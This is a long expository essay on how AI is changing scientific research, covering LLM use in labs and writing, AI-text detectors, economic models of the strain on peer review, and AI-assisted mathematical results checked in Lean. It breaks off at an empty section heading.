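# How AI Is Changing Research: Discovery, Scholarly Work and Access to the Literature

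## How research is organised and where AI enters it

Scientific research is organised work to produce new claims about the world and check them. Computers have helped with both for decades, and AI methods had spread across many sciences well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) points out. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write, summarise, code and reason in words. Researchers now use LLMs to search the literature, analyse data and draft papers. Referees use them to assess papers, and some AI systems carry out whole projects with little human help. As a result, research has become easier to produce, but verification, the work of establishing that a claim is true, has not necessarily become easier. Much of the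 dispute about AI in science stems from that difference.

### One project, from question to correction

Suppose a university laboratory wants to know why a common bacterium has stopped responding to an antibiotic. The head of the laboratory, usually a professor, chooses the question and applies for a grant. LLMs already help at this stage by suggesting hypotheses and drafting proposals. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) consider the benefit of tools that generate questions subtler than that of tools that help design things.

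Doctoral students, technicians and postdocs (researchers with doctorates who hold temporary posts) do most of the daily work. Larger American universities had 394,534 researchers, 414,120 technicians and 278,196 support staff in research in 2024, according to *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel at higher education institutions* from NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering. Science, engineering and health departments enrolled 312,148 doctoral students and employed 69,877 postdocs that year, both records, according to NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026). The two surveys overlap, so their figures can't be added together.

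A doctoral student typically begins by reading the literature, which can take months. A literature assistant, an AI tool that searches papers and writes an answer citing them, can return a first summary in minutes. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a 2026 review, rates assistants such as OpenScholar, which tie their answers to identified passages, as more defensible than LLMs that write freely. Castellacci and colleagues describe doctoral training as an apprenticeship in which people learn to write by writing and to code by debugging, so students who leave these tasks to AI may not learn the skills themselves.

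Technicians and students then grow the bacteria and run the tests, and a postdoc analyses the results. AI can predict the shape of the protein that the antibiotic attacks, and an LLM can write the analysis code. Technicians write code too, and their main tasks include programming and data analysis as well as operating equipment and preparing samples (NCSES, 2025). There are signs that teams have begun to divide this work differently. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined the contribution statements of 137,120 papers with several authors. After 2022 the average contributor reported fewer roles, and software and validation work became more common while conceptual and management roles became rarer. The comparison is descriptive, so it does not show whether LLMs caused these changes.

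First and last authors tend to write different parts of a paper. In *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, Yang, Pei and Wu (2025) traced authors across more than 730,000 papers by the personal typing shortcuts they reuse in their source files. First authors, often junior, concentrate on methods and results, while last authors, often heads of laboratories, concentrate on the introduction and discussion. LLMs are used in every part, but not equally. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 contain some LLM-assisted text. When they compare passages of equal length, the estimated share is 68% for discussions and 32% for methods. Signs of LLM use are therefore most common in the kind of section that senior authors tend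 to write, although the two studies cover different fields.

Many laboratories next post the paper as a preprint, a version that anyone can read before peer review. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use the server arXiv, and biologists use bioRxiv. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but not whether it is right. Posting takes days, establishes who was first and brings early comments. It also costs authors almost nothing, and growth in submissions has led some servers to set limits.

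In peer review, other specialists assess a manuscript before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. An editor, who may be a working professor or a full-time employee of the journal, rejects many manuscripts without review and sends the rest to perhaps two or three referees. The referees usually work unpaid and anonymously. They judge whether the paper's methods could support its claims, but they rarely repeat an experiment or rerun an analysis. Computer science relies mainly on conferences, which collect thousands of papers by one deadline and need thousands of reviews a few weeks later.

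Castellacci and colleagues report that many journals forbid referees to use AI, and that referees use it anyway. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) tabulates earlier studies, which estimate that AI generated about 20% of 2025 reviews at ICLR, a large AI conference, and about 12% at the journal *Nature Communications*. AI systems can also review papers on their own. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested such systems on clean copies of real papers, and a panel judged every objection they raised. For most systems, fewer than 9% of objections to astrophysics papers were clearly false, but three of them had rates between 11.5% and 22.7% on machine-learning papers. A low rate of false alarms is useful to an editor, but it does not measure how many real errors a system misses.

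After acceptance, the publisher edits and issues the paper, and any further checking depends on whoever happens to look. This checking is nobody's main job and earns little credit. Another laboratory may fail to reproduce the result, or a reader may spot a duplicated image. The journal can then publish a correction or retract the paper, which leaves it on record but marked as unreliable. The publisher Frontiers retracted a review of sperm stem cells after concerns about its AI-generated figures, which the editor and referees had let through. AI tools now add errors to published papers and are also used to search for them.

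### Prediction tools, language models and agents

"AI" in the story above covers three kinds of software: specialised prediction tools, LLMs and agents. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the standard example of a specialised prediction tool. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and a laboratory can compare the prediction with a measured structure. LLMs produce text or code on any subject, so no single test covers their output, and a fluent paragraph may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. An AI agent, usually an LLM connected to tools such as search, code or laboratory software, carries out many-step tasks on its own, and whoever checks the result may have to go back through each step. Agents can already produce whole papers. Lu and colleagues, whose work Castellacci and colleagues cite, reported an entirely AI-generated manuscript that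 scored high enough for acceptance at a 2025 machine-learning workshop.

Studies that announce an effect of "AI on science" may have measured any of these. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) counts a paper as using AI if an algorithm finds LLM wording in its abstract. Hao and colleagues, in a study of 41.3 million papers summarised by Castellacci and colleagues, looked instead for papers that use AI methods in the research, including machine learning from long before ChatGPT. A laboratory that relies on AlphaFold but writes its own prose is an AI user only by Hao and colleagues' definition, while a historian who has an LLM tidy her abstract is an AI user only by the wording test. Zheng and colleagues cite a survey of 816 scientists in which those who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to use it for other research tasks, but that link is too weak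 for a result about one kind of tool to serve as evidence about another.

### Papers as the currency of careers

Universities and funders can seldom judge a scientist's work for themselves, since it may take a specialist to follow it, so they count papers and citations and look at the standing of the journals. These signals worked tolerably well because they were hard to obtain. A paper took months of skilled labour and had to pass referees, and a citation meant that another researcher had found a use for the work. Castellacci and colleagues observe that hiring and grant committees use this record both to reward past work and to predict what a person will do next. Competition for jobs makes the record matter more. According to *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, the number of American postdocs grew fourfold between 1979 and 2023, while moves from postdoc to faculty jobs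 declined.

Credit has never matched contribution exactly. In the 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists who are already well known receive a disproportionate share of citations, which he called the Matthew effect. Good prose was also an imperfect signal. A clear, well-organised manuscript took time and training, so a hurried reader could treat it as a sign of care, but this favoured native speakers of English and people who could pay an editor. LLMs make it easy for anyone to write polished prose, and some researchers argue that polish is no longer much evidence of quality.

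Researchers have little reason to disclose that they used an LLM. Castellacci and colleagues cite findings that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose LLM use, and that disclosure lowers readers' rating of a manuscript by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Anyone estimating how much scientific writing LLMs produce therefore has to infer it from the text.

### How AI-text detectors work

An AI-text detector is software that estimates from wording how much of a text an LLM wrote. Many studies of whole collections use a method from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to peer reviews. Liang and colleagues took reviews known to be human and had an LLM write reviews from the same instructions. They then counted how often each adjective occurred in the human and LLM sentences. From these frequencies they calculated the probability of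 each new sentence if a human wrote it (P) and if an LLM did (Q). They modelled the collection as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, and estimated the LLM share as the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable. They tested the method on mixtures with a known LLM share.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that "notably" occurs in 1% of human sentences, 10% of LLM sentences and 4% of the sentences in a collection. Then a third of the collection's sentences must come from an LLM, because two-thirds of 1% plus one-third of 10% is 4%. With 100,000 sentences, chance would move that estimate by only a point or two. The same word is poor evidence about any one sentence, because humans wrote one in six of the sentences that contain it, and nine in ten LLM sentences do not contain it at all. Longer texts give more clues, but a single paper still reflects the quirks of its own writer, which a collection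 averages out.

A larger sample does not reduce errors that all point the same way. One source of such errors is the LLM text used for comparison. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated AI shares of 35% and 18% because the researchers had used different prompts and models. The human text used for comparison can also cause bias. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) applied a mixture estimate to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and found an average "AI" share of 4.4%. The share was 17% in economics and management and under 1% in mathematics, and it was higher for the United States than for Russia. Human writers in some places and fields already wrote in the style that LLMs later adopted. When Wu and Yao compared each country and field with its own earlier writing, the spread between groups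 fell by about two-thirds, though an average share of 4% to 5% remained.

Holzwarth and colleagues use trends in human writing instead of LLM samples. "These" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, whereas the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Only the other 67% could reveal LLM use by gaining the word, so the 17 extra points imply that LLMs touched at least 17/67, or 25%, of abstracts. Using large sets of marker words raises this minimum, which comes close to the true share once nearly every LLM-edited paper contains at least one of them. In simulated collections, the method's estimates were within two percentage points of the true share. Its 89% estimate counts papers with LLM help anywhere in the text, which may mean a few edited sentences. It also depends on a forecast of how people would have written without LLMs, and people may since have picked up the vocabulary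 or learned to avoid it. The vocabulary also changes over time. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found that some of the telltale words declined from 2024 to 2025 while others kept rising.

### Judging a single paper

Editors and universities often want to know whether AI wrote a particular document. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, on the theory that machine text is more predictable. Others are trained on labelled examples of human and machine text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers of English had written before ChatGPT. One of the three works at Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the texts. Depending on the detector, between 0% and 100% of the manuscripts were wrongly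 labelled as AI, and six of the 13 detectors mislabelled more than 85%. After a human editor corrected the manuscripts, one detector's error rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. These detectors respond to style, which is only loosely connected with who wrote the text.

Commercial detectors do much better on unedited text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram caught more than 90% of fully AI-written reviews and flagged no human ones, while open-source detectors that rely on how predictable a text is missed reviews from newer models. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. Even with no errors in 306 abstracts, the true false-positive rate could still be about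 1%, and at that rate a journal screening 10,000 human-written manuscripts would wrongly flag about 100.

AI detectors have trouble with text that a person wrote and an LLM polished. After Karr and colleagues had an LLM improve the prose of the same old abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Their instructions allowed changes beyond grammar, so the figures probably overstate the risk for an author who only fixes articles and commas. But a high score cannot distinguish a scientist who used an LLM to put her own findings into better English from one who used it to invent them, and most journals treat those cases very differently. An accused author also cannot check the result, because, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, a detector returns a label and a probability with no evidence that anyone could examine. A plagiarism checker,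 by contrast, shows the copied passage.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Wording is one of several sources of evidence. Economic models work out what should follow, under stated assumptions, if research becomes cheaper to produce. Reported discoveries show that an AI system reached a particular result at least once, but researchers seldom report failures. Tests on set tasks measure how often a system succeeds when someone knows the right answer or can judge whether an answer is right. Randomised experiments give a tool to some researchers at random and not to others, so they can isolate the tool's effects.

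Surveys record who uses AI and for what, as far as people admit it, and employment data show whether hiring has changed. Publication records can reveal changes in output and topics across millions of papers. Event studies help to separate the influence of AI from existing trends by comparing people before and after an event with a known date with people the event did not affect. Audits of search tools establish which papers AI shows readers. Review records show how much refereeing AI now does and whether scores change with it. Forensic studies count traces of carelessness or fraud, such as references to works that do not exist. Rule changes at preprint servers, publishers and funders show which problems these institutions thought serious enough to act on.

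## What economic models predict when producing research gets cheaper

The simplest economic model of research treats a project as a set of tasks, each of which takes a share of the total time. Suppose that reading, coding and drafting take up 60% of a project, and that AI makes them ten times faster. Those tasks then take 6% of the original time and the others still take 40%, so the project runs 1/(0.40 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times faster. Even if AI did the first group instantly, the project would run only 2.5 times faster. Extending AI to more tasks therefore helps more than making it even faster at the same ones. A hundredfold speed-up of the same 60% would raise the overall gain only to about 2.5, whereas a tenfold speed-up of 80% of the work would raise it to about 3.6.

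This arithmetic assumes that every project needs the same amount of every task. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats that as one possibility among several. In his model, how much a field speeds up depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If a chemistry group could use cheap simulations to skip half of its laboratory tests, the bottleneck would be weaker, the slow 40% would shrink, and the ceiling of 2.5 would no longer apply. Agrawal and colleagues cite a calculation for the whole economy that assumes strong bottlenecks. Cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP, so automating all of it would raise output by only 50%, because the other two-thirds would continue at the old speed.

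Records of how long whole projects take could contradict the bottleneck account. If a field sped up by more than the tasks AI has not sped up would allow, its teams must have found a way around those tasks. Speed-ups measured on single tasks cannot test the account.

### Better designs and scarce expertise

AI can also improve the output of one stage so that a later stage needs less work. Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a team that wants a small molecule to bind to a faulty protein. In any period the team finds a question with probability α and an idea worth pursuing with probability βA, which grows with the stock of existing ideas, A. Each molecule it tests succeeds with probability γ, and each scientist can run δ tests. The expected number of discoveries per scientist is α × βA × γ × δ.

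If AI proposes better molecules and raises γ from 1% to 10%, the team needs about 10 tests per success instead of 100, and discoveries per scientist rise tenfold. Better designs therefore save testing time too, whereas in the time arithmetic a faster design stage saves only design time. A weak stage still limits output, since a team that rarely finds a good question will make few discoveries however good its molecules are. Agrawal and colleagues expect the largest gains in design problems with a vast number of options, a clear goal and plenty of data. They assume that other stages will need human judgement for another ten years or so, for example to decide which anomaly is worth studying.

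Their chapter also covers who can use the tools. It divides scientists into AI-experts, who know both their field and the tools, and ordinary scientists, who know only their field. AI can be used on some research tasks, and technical progress widens that range. Only the experts can use AI on these tasks, so the same advance raises output more when the workforce has more experts. Better technology and wider training therefore amplify each other's effects, which makes the gains non-linear. Early experts can earn high wages as they take over tasks from ordinary scientists. Training more people reduces that wage premium and raises output further.

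A companion model instead assumes that everyone has the tools but that scientists differ in their other skills. AI may then open a task to people with general training or close it to all but a few specialists. Output depends on how evenly skills cover the tasks, which Agrawal and colleagues measure with a geometric mean. As a rough illustration, two tasks with 50 scientists each score 50, but if 40 people move from one task to the other, the score falls to 30. In materials science, AI could draw people into design and leave the physical synthesis of new materials thinly staffed. There is some evidence of the opposite adjustment in biology. Cavalli, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived, to validate and interpret its predictions.

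Both models would be much less convincing if AI agents became so easy to direct that untrained laboratories gained as much from them as trained ones, or if agents could supply the judgement themselves. Comparing laboratories with similar tools but different training would show whether expertise is the constraint.

### When weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones

In the drug example, a test settles whether a molecule works, but most papers face no such test before publication. A journal has to decide how much of its referees' time to give each paper, and Achim (2026) models that decision in *The Verification Bottleneck*.

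Researchers in the model differ in quality. Each knows how good her own work is, but the editor sees only her paper's scope, which is any visible, costly feature that adds both to the paper's potential value and to the work of checking it, such as the number of experiments. Before anyone submits, the editor announces how deeply referees will review papers of each scope. Researchers then choose what to write, weighing the cost of producing a paper against its "verified value", the scientific contribution they expect review to establish. Wider scope and deeper review both raise verified value, and the same review establishes more when the work is better. Referees volunteer more hours when they expect an hour to establish more. AI lowers the cost of producing scope but not the cost of a referee's hour.

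In a made-up example, an editor offers light review for small papers and thorough review for large ones. Thorough review is worth 5 units more than light review to a weaker researcher, but a large paper costs her 8 units more to produce, so she submits a small one. A stronger researcher gains more from thorough review and submits a large paper. Scope therefore separates the two without the editor knowing in advance which is stronger. If AI cuts production costs by three-quarters, the large paper costs the weaker researcher only 2 units more, so she writes it too and scope no longer separates them.

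The editor could respond by requiring even larger papers for thorough review. If costs rise in proportion to scope, the gap in scope would have to be four times as wide to restore the old deterrent, and referees would have to check all the extra material. Achim proves that, as production gets cheaper, preserving a fixed advantage for the stronger researchers' option eventually requires more referee hours than any finite budget allows.

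The editor can also make imitation less rewarding by reviewing large papers less deeply and small papers more deeply. This protects the sorting but wastes effort, because an extra hour on a strong paper would establish more than the last hour spent on a weak one. The editor cannot move that hour without attracting imitators. Finally, the editor can treat everyone alike.

Achim shows that, beyond a certain level of technology, making papers easier to produce cannot increase verified knowledge for a given amount of referee time, and may reduce it. Any arrangement that deters imitation when papers are easy to produce would also have deterred it when they were harder to produce, so an editor could have used it earlier, with the same referee hours and the same result.

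If an hour of refereeing achieves less, referees offer fewer hours. Suppose that 10% more referee time would yield 5% more verified knowledge, and that each referee's marginal cost rises in proportion to the hours given. An initial 3% loss of verified knowledge then grows to about 4% once referees cut their hours.

The decline can level off, because further cuts in production costs have no effect once the editor treats everyone alike. But it continues without end if combining wide scope with lighter review is an especially efficient way to check strong researchers' work. In that case the editor has a reason to keep separate tracks and still gives something up to deter imitators.

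The result reverses when the editor can see quality. Researchers then gain nothing by imitation, and the editor can send referees where they establish the most. Cheaper production makes more good projects worth pursuing, so verified knowledge and referee time both rise or hold steady. The bottleneck therefore comes from hidden quality and does not require a flood of papers, since the number of researchers in the model is fixed. A fall in verified knowledge also does not prove that society is worse off, because researchers spend less on producing papers. Achim finds that total surplus, after all costs, can rise or fall.

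The pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumption that AI does not reduce the effort of refereeing. If that effort fell as fast as the effort of writing, the argument would no longer hold. Achim also assumes that authors want deep review because it certifies more of their work. Many real authors would rather have a quick acceptance, and demanding review would itself deter them. Achim proves that a threshold exists but does not estimate where it lies, so the model cannot show that any field has crossed it.

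Journals could test the central mechanism by checking whether the number of experiments in a paper predicts successful replication as well for AI-assisted papers as it did for older ones. If it does, scope has kept its value as a signal. Achim cites less direct evidence. More sophisticated writing is associated with lower publication success among LLM-assisted manuscripts and higher success among human-written ones, but this finding concerns prose, not scope. Reviewers are also accepting a smaller share of invitations, which fits the model, but that decline began long before LLMs, and the acceptance rate does not measure the total hours referees spend reviewing.

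### Cheaper checking, earlier screening and fees

In Achim's model, anything that lets referees establish more per hour raises verified knowledge and leads referees to spend more time reviewing. Software that checks calculations, code or formal proofs could do this. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proposes that authors declare one main claim and attach a plan for checking it. It also proposes rigorous audits of a few randomly chosen accepted papers, which can deter fabrication even if audits are rare. If a fabricated paper is worth 10 units to its author and exposure would mean losing 300, a 5% chance of an audit that exposes it creates an expected loss of 15, which is more than the author stands to gain.

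AI reviewers are a riskier way to reduce the work of checking papers, because they may share the mistakes of the AI that helped to write them. If nine independent studies of a yes-or-no question each have a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all nine took their answer from the same AI system, that figure would fall to 70%. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models this problem with readers who have limited attention and can ignore a paper, check it or trust it. Above a certain share of AI-written papers, shared errors determine the consensus. This happens sooner when AI reviewers favour papers that agree with their own answer, because they filter out the dissenting work that could correct those errors.

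Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that such shared errors are common. The errors of leading models from four providers had pairwise correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. The objection is much weaker against tools that rerun an analysis or check a proof line by line, because their results do not depend on what an AI system has already learned.

Better information before review helps because an editor who can already tell strong papers from weak ones has less need to sort them by scope. In Achim's model, this information becomes more valuable as papers get easier to produce, provided authors can't manipulate it. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) simulates a process in which other authors first sort short summaries, about ten an hour, and full reviews come later. The sorters don't need to be very accurate to match current review, because a single full review correlates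 only about 0.54 with a paper's quality in the model. Even if every judgement were twice as noisy as today's, the process would accept 90% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. Its performance would fall to today's level only if the sorters were about six times as noisy. However, the simulation leaves out low-effort submissions and authors who game the summaries, and both could appear when papers are easier to produce.

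A fee can replace the deterrent that AI removes. In the earlier example, the weaker researcher gained 5 units from thorough review and used 2 producing the larger paper. If submitting a large paper cost over 3 units more than submitting a small one, she would go back to writing small papers, while the stronger researcher would keep writing large ones if she still found the fee worth paying. A flat fee would not have this effect because it adds the same amount to both options. It would discourage some people from submitting at all, but it wouldn't change which option the others prefer. Journal fees are typically flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged for submission, with a median fee of $143.

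Achim also considers a market in which authors buy the referee time that their papers use. Authors then bear the full cost of review, and cheaper production raises total surplus even though quality remains hidden. The market would need a way to reward good reviewing, since paying by the hour or by the report doesn't reward care or thoroughness.

### The loop between submissions and noisy reviews

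Other models start from the number of papers. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if each researcher writes k times as many manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time available to check each one falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. If researchers write three times as many, an hour of checking per manuscript falls to about 20 minutes.

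Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, also account for how authors react. Their basic model has one elite journal with limited space and one large journal that takes everything else. An author has a rough idea of how good her paper is. Submitting to the elite journal costs her c, which includes the delay before she can publish elsewhere, and acceptance is worth v. She submits only if her chance of acceptance is at least c/v, so if v is five times c, she needs a 20% chance. Authors of weaker papers don't submit to the elite journal, which saves referees a great deal of work.

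Noisy reviews weaken this self-restraint. When referees make larger errors, mediocre papers are more likely to be accepted and good ones less likely, so more researchers submit mediocre papers. The extra submissions force editors to overwork their best referees or find less qualified ones, which makes reviews even noisier.

Bergstrom and Gross do not model AI, but making papers easier to write would lower c in their equations. In one of their illustrations, the journal has room for 20% of all papers, and the errors of authors and referees vary as much as true quality does. Solving the equations with those values shows that about 54% of authors submit when v is five times c, and about 74% submit if c halves. If referees' errors then double, about 90% submit. The journal publishes the same number of papers in all three cases, so the extra submissions only add to the rejections. Halving c probably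 overstates the effect of writing tools, since they don't shorten the delay.

When several elite journals compete, authors can send a rejected paper to the next one, and each attempt uses new referees. Noisy reviews make this worse, because authors learn little from a rejection and have good reason to try again. The loop also prolongs the effects of temporary surges, because reviews are still poor when a surge ends and continue to attract hopeful authors. In principle, the loop could run until every author submits every paper. In an earlier version, *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025), Bergstrom and Gross call that outcome unlikely under reasonable settings.

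The argument requires reviews to get worse as the load grows. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) assumes that noise rises as a power of the share of papers that reach review, a form motivated by review data from the AI conference ICLR. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the load would make reviews about 41% noisier. With an exponent of zero, load would not affect noise and there would be no loop. Conferences could check this by having two groups of referees assess the same papers each year. If the groups agreed as often in busy years as in quiet ones, that would undercut the main assumption behind the loop. Bergstrom and Gross also take the quality of manuscripts as given, so their model cannot represent AI that makes papers better or worse.

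Bergstrom and Gross are more sceptical of fees than Achim. Fees favour authors at rich institutions, and Bergstrom and Gross conjecture that a journal that raised its submission costs would lose strong authors, who have good chances elsewhere, and attract weaker ones, who care more about facing fewer competitors. Achim models a single editor, so his analysis leaves out competition between journals. Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, whom Achim cites, show that well-chosen fees can prevent the welfare losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions, but whether fees work in practice depends partly on whether journals could introduce them together.

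Bergstrom and Gross find that desk rejection, in which an editor turns a paper down without review, can benefit authors, readers and referees when a journal has its own referees. But when journals share referees, each journal bears only part of the harm from overusing them, so each sends out too many papers for review. Bergstrom and Gross see more promise in paying referees and in passing reviews from one journal to the next.

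### Private gains and social returns

Suppose 500 authors of similar ability each send one paper to a journal with 100 places, so each has a one-in-five chance of acceptance. An author who uses AI to write a second paper of the same standard roughly doubles her expected number of acceptances. If all 500 do the same, 1,000 papers compete for 100 places, and each author's expected number of acceptances falls back to 0.2. Referees have half as long for each paper, but an author who went back to writing one paper would halve her own expected acceptances. The example leaves out some real gains, since a second paper may be worth reading and can appear elsewhere. The conflict between individual and collective interests is sharpest where authors compete for something fixed, such as places in a journal, jobs or referees' attention.

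Castellacci and colleagues trace the gap between private and social returns to three causes. One is that evaluators cannot tell how much of a paper the AI contributed, so a committee may hire a skilled user of AI when it wanted a skilled researcher. They compare this with the economist George Akerlof's analysis of markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. Because committees also use papers to decide whom to hire, Castellacci and colleagues only partly accept the argument that science exists to produce knowledge, so a better paper is better however its author wrote it. Compulsory disclosure of AI use would address this problem if evaluators could verify it.

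The next cause is harm to the knowledge that all researchers share. Each scientist benefits from moving towards questions with plenty of data, where AI works best, but if everyone does so, the range of topics narrows. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, while AI adoption is associated with a 4.6% contraction in the range of topics studied. Disclosure would not prevent this, since authors could report their use of AI honestly and still choose the same popular questions. Castellacci and colleagues add that measures of novelty and disruption have not risen in step with publications. This is limited evidence, because many of those measures rely on citations that take years to accumulate. If they began to rise along with output, the case for a conflict would weaken considerably.

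The remaining cause is the loss of skills that people acquire by doing the work. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which AI gives people good advice on their particular problems, so they put less effort into learning. That effort also maintained the general knowledge that everyone draws on. In the model, if the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, general knowledge eventually disappears. Early evidence suggests that how much people cut back depends on how they use the tool. In two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, which Castellacci and colleagues cite, students learning to program did equally well on average with and without an LLM. Those who asked it for solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more.

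## Discoveries made with AI: what the reported cases show

Achim's pessimistic result assumes that AI makes papers easier to write but no easier to referee. In mathematics that assumption has become doubtful, because software can now check some proofs completely. AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026, and in two cases outsiders confirmed the result within about a day. Laboratory claims can take weeks or months to confirm, and papers that report routine computer experiments may never be confirmed.

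### Two counterexamples

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed ε above zero, every arrangement has fewer than n^(1+ε) such pairs once n is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved this. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, the model proved that for some ε above zero there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

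Lijie Chen ran the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, and OpenAI is the paper's only listed author. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to write a companion paper. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that work elsewhere too. The model found its counterexample by applying known tools where nobody seems to have applied them before.

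The answer to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was much easier to check than to find. A polynomial map takes a few numbers and returns the same number of outputs, each calculated by adding and multiplying the inputs. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the entire map. This is true with one variable, because the graph of a map with a constant derivative is a straight line.

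In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) records that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. A reader can check the counterexample by computing nine derivatives and one determinant, then finding two inputs that give the same output. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does this with a short piece of Mathematica code. Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified the result by the next morning, and Ramos and colleagues soon confirmed it in the proof-checking program Isabelle.

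Terence Tao noted in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. But nobody yet knows quite why it works. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which products of variables appear in the formula, but they leave the coefficients as an open problem.

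### What a Lean certificate establishes

Few results can be checked so quickly. Long proofs can hide mistakes that their authors and first readers miss. Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein withdrew a proof of the conjecture after Paata Ivanishvili found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. The conjecture is roughly that if a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question by reading its data T times, an ordinary computer can answer it on most inputs without needing exponentially more reads.

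Physical Superintelligence, a startup, proved the conjecture in early November 2026. Its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). The proof came with a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson reported that month that human experts had also gone through and understood the proof.

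Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones, so a proof with a flawed lemma like the one in Keller and Klein's paper would not pass. Most Lean work builds on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that experts have checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) traces Lean's rise partly to 2021, when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a complicated new proof of his.

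A proof checked in Lean can still mislead if the formal statement doesn't match the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, starts with this problem. Its example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole-number solutions of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of 3 or more. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this at once.

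Longer statements are harder to inspect. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

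The Lean code released with a paper sometimes proves less than the paper does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, many with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts around 38, or about one in eight, for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

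Someone also has to run the code. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Xena's author to look at it. His own machine ran out of memory, so he could not confirm that the code compiled until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

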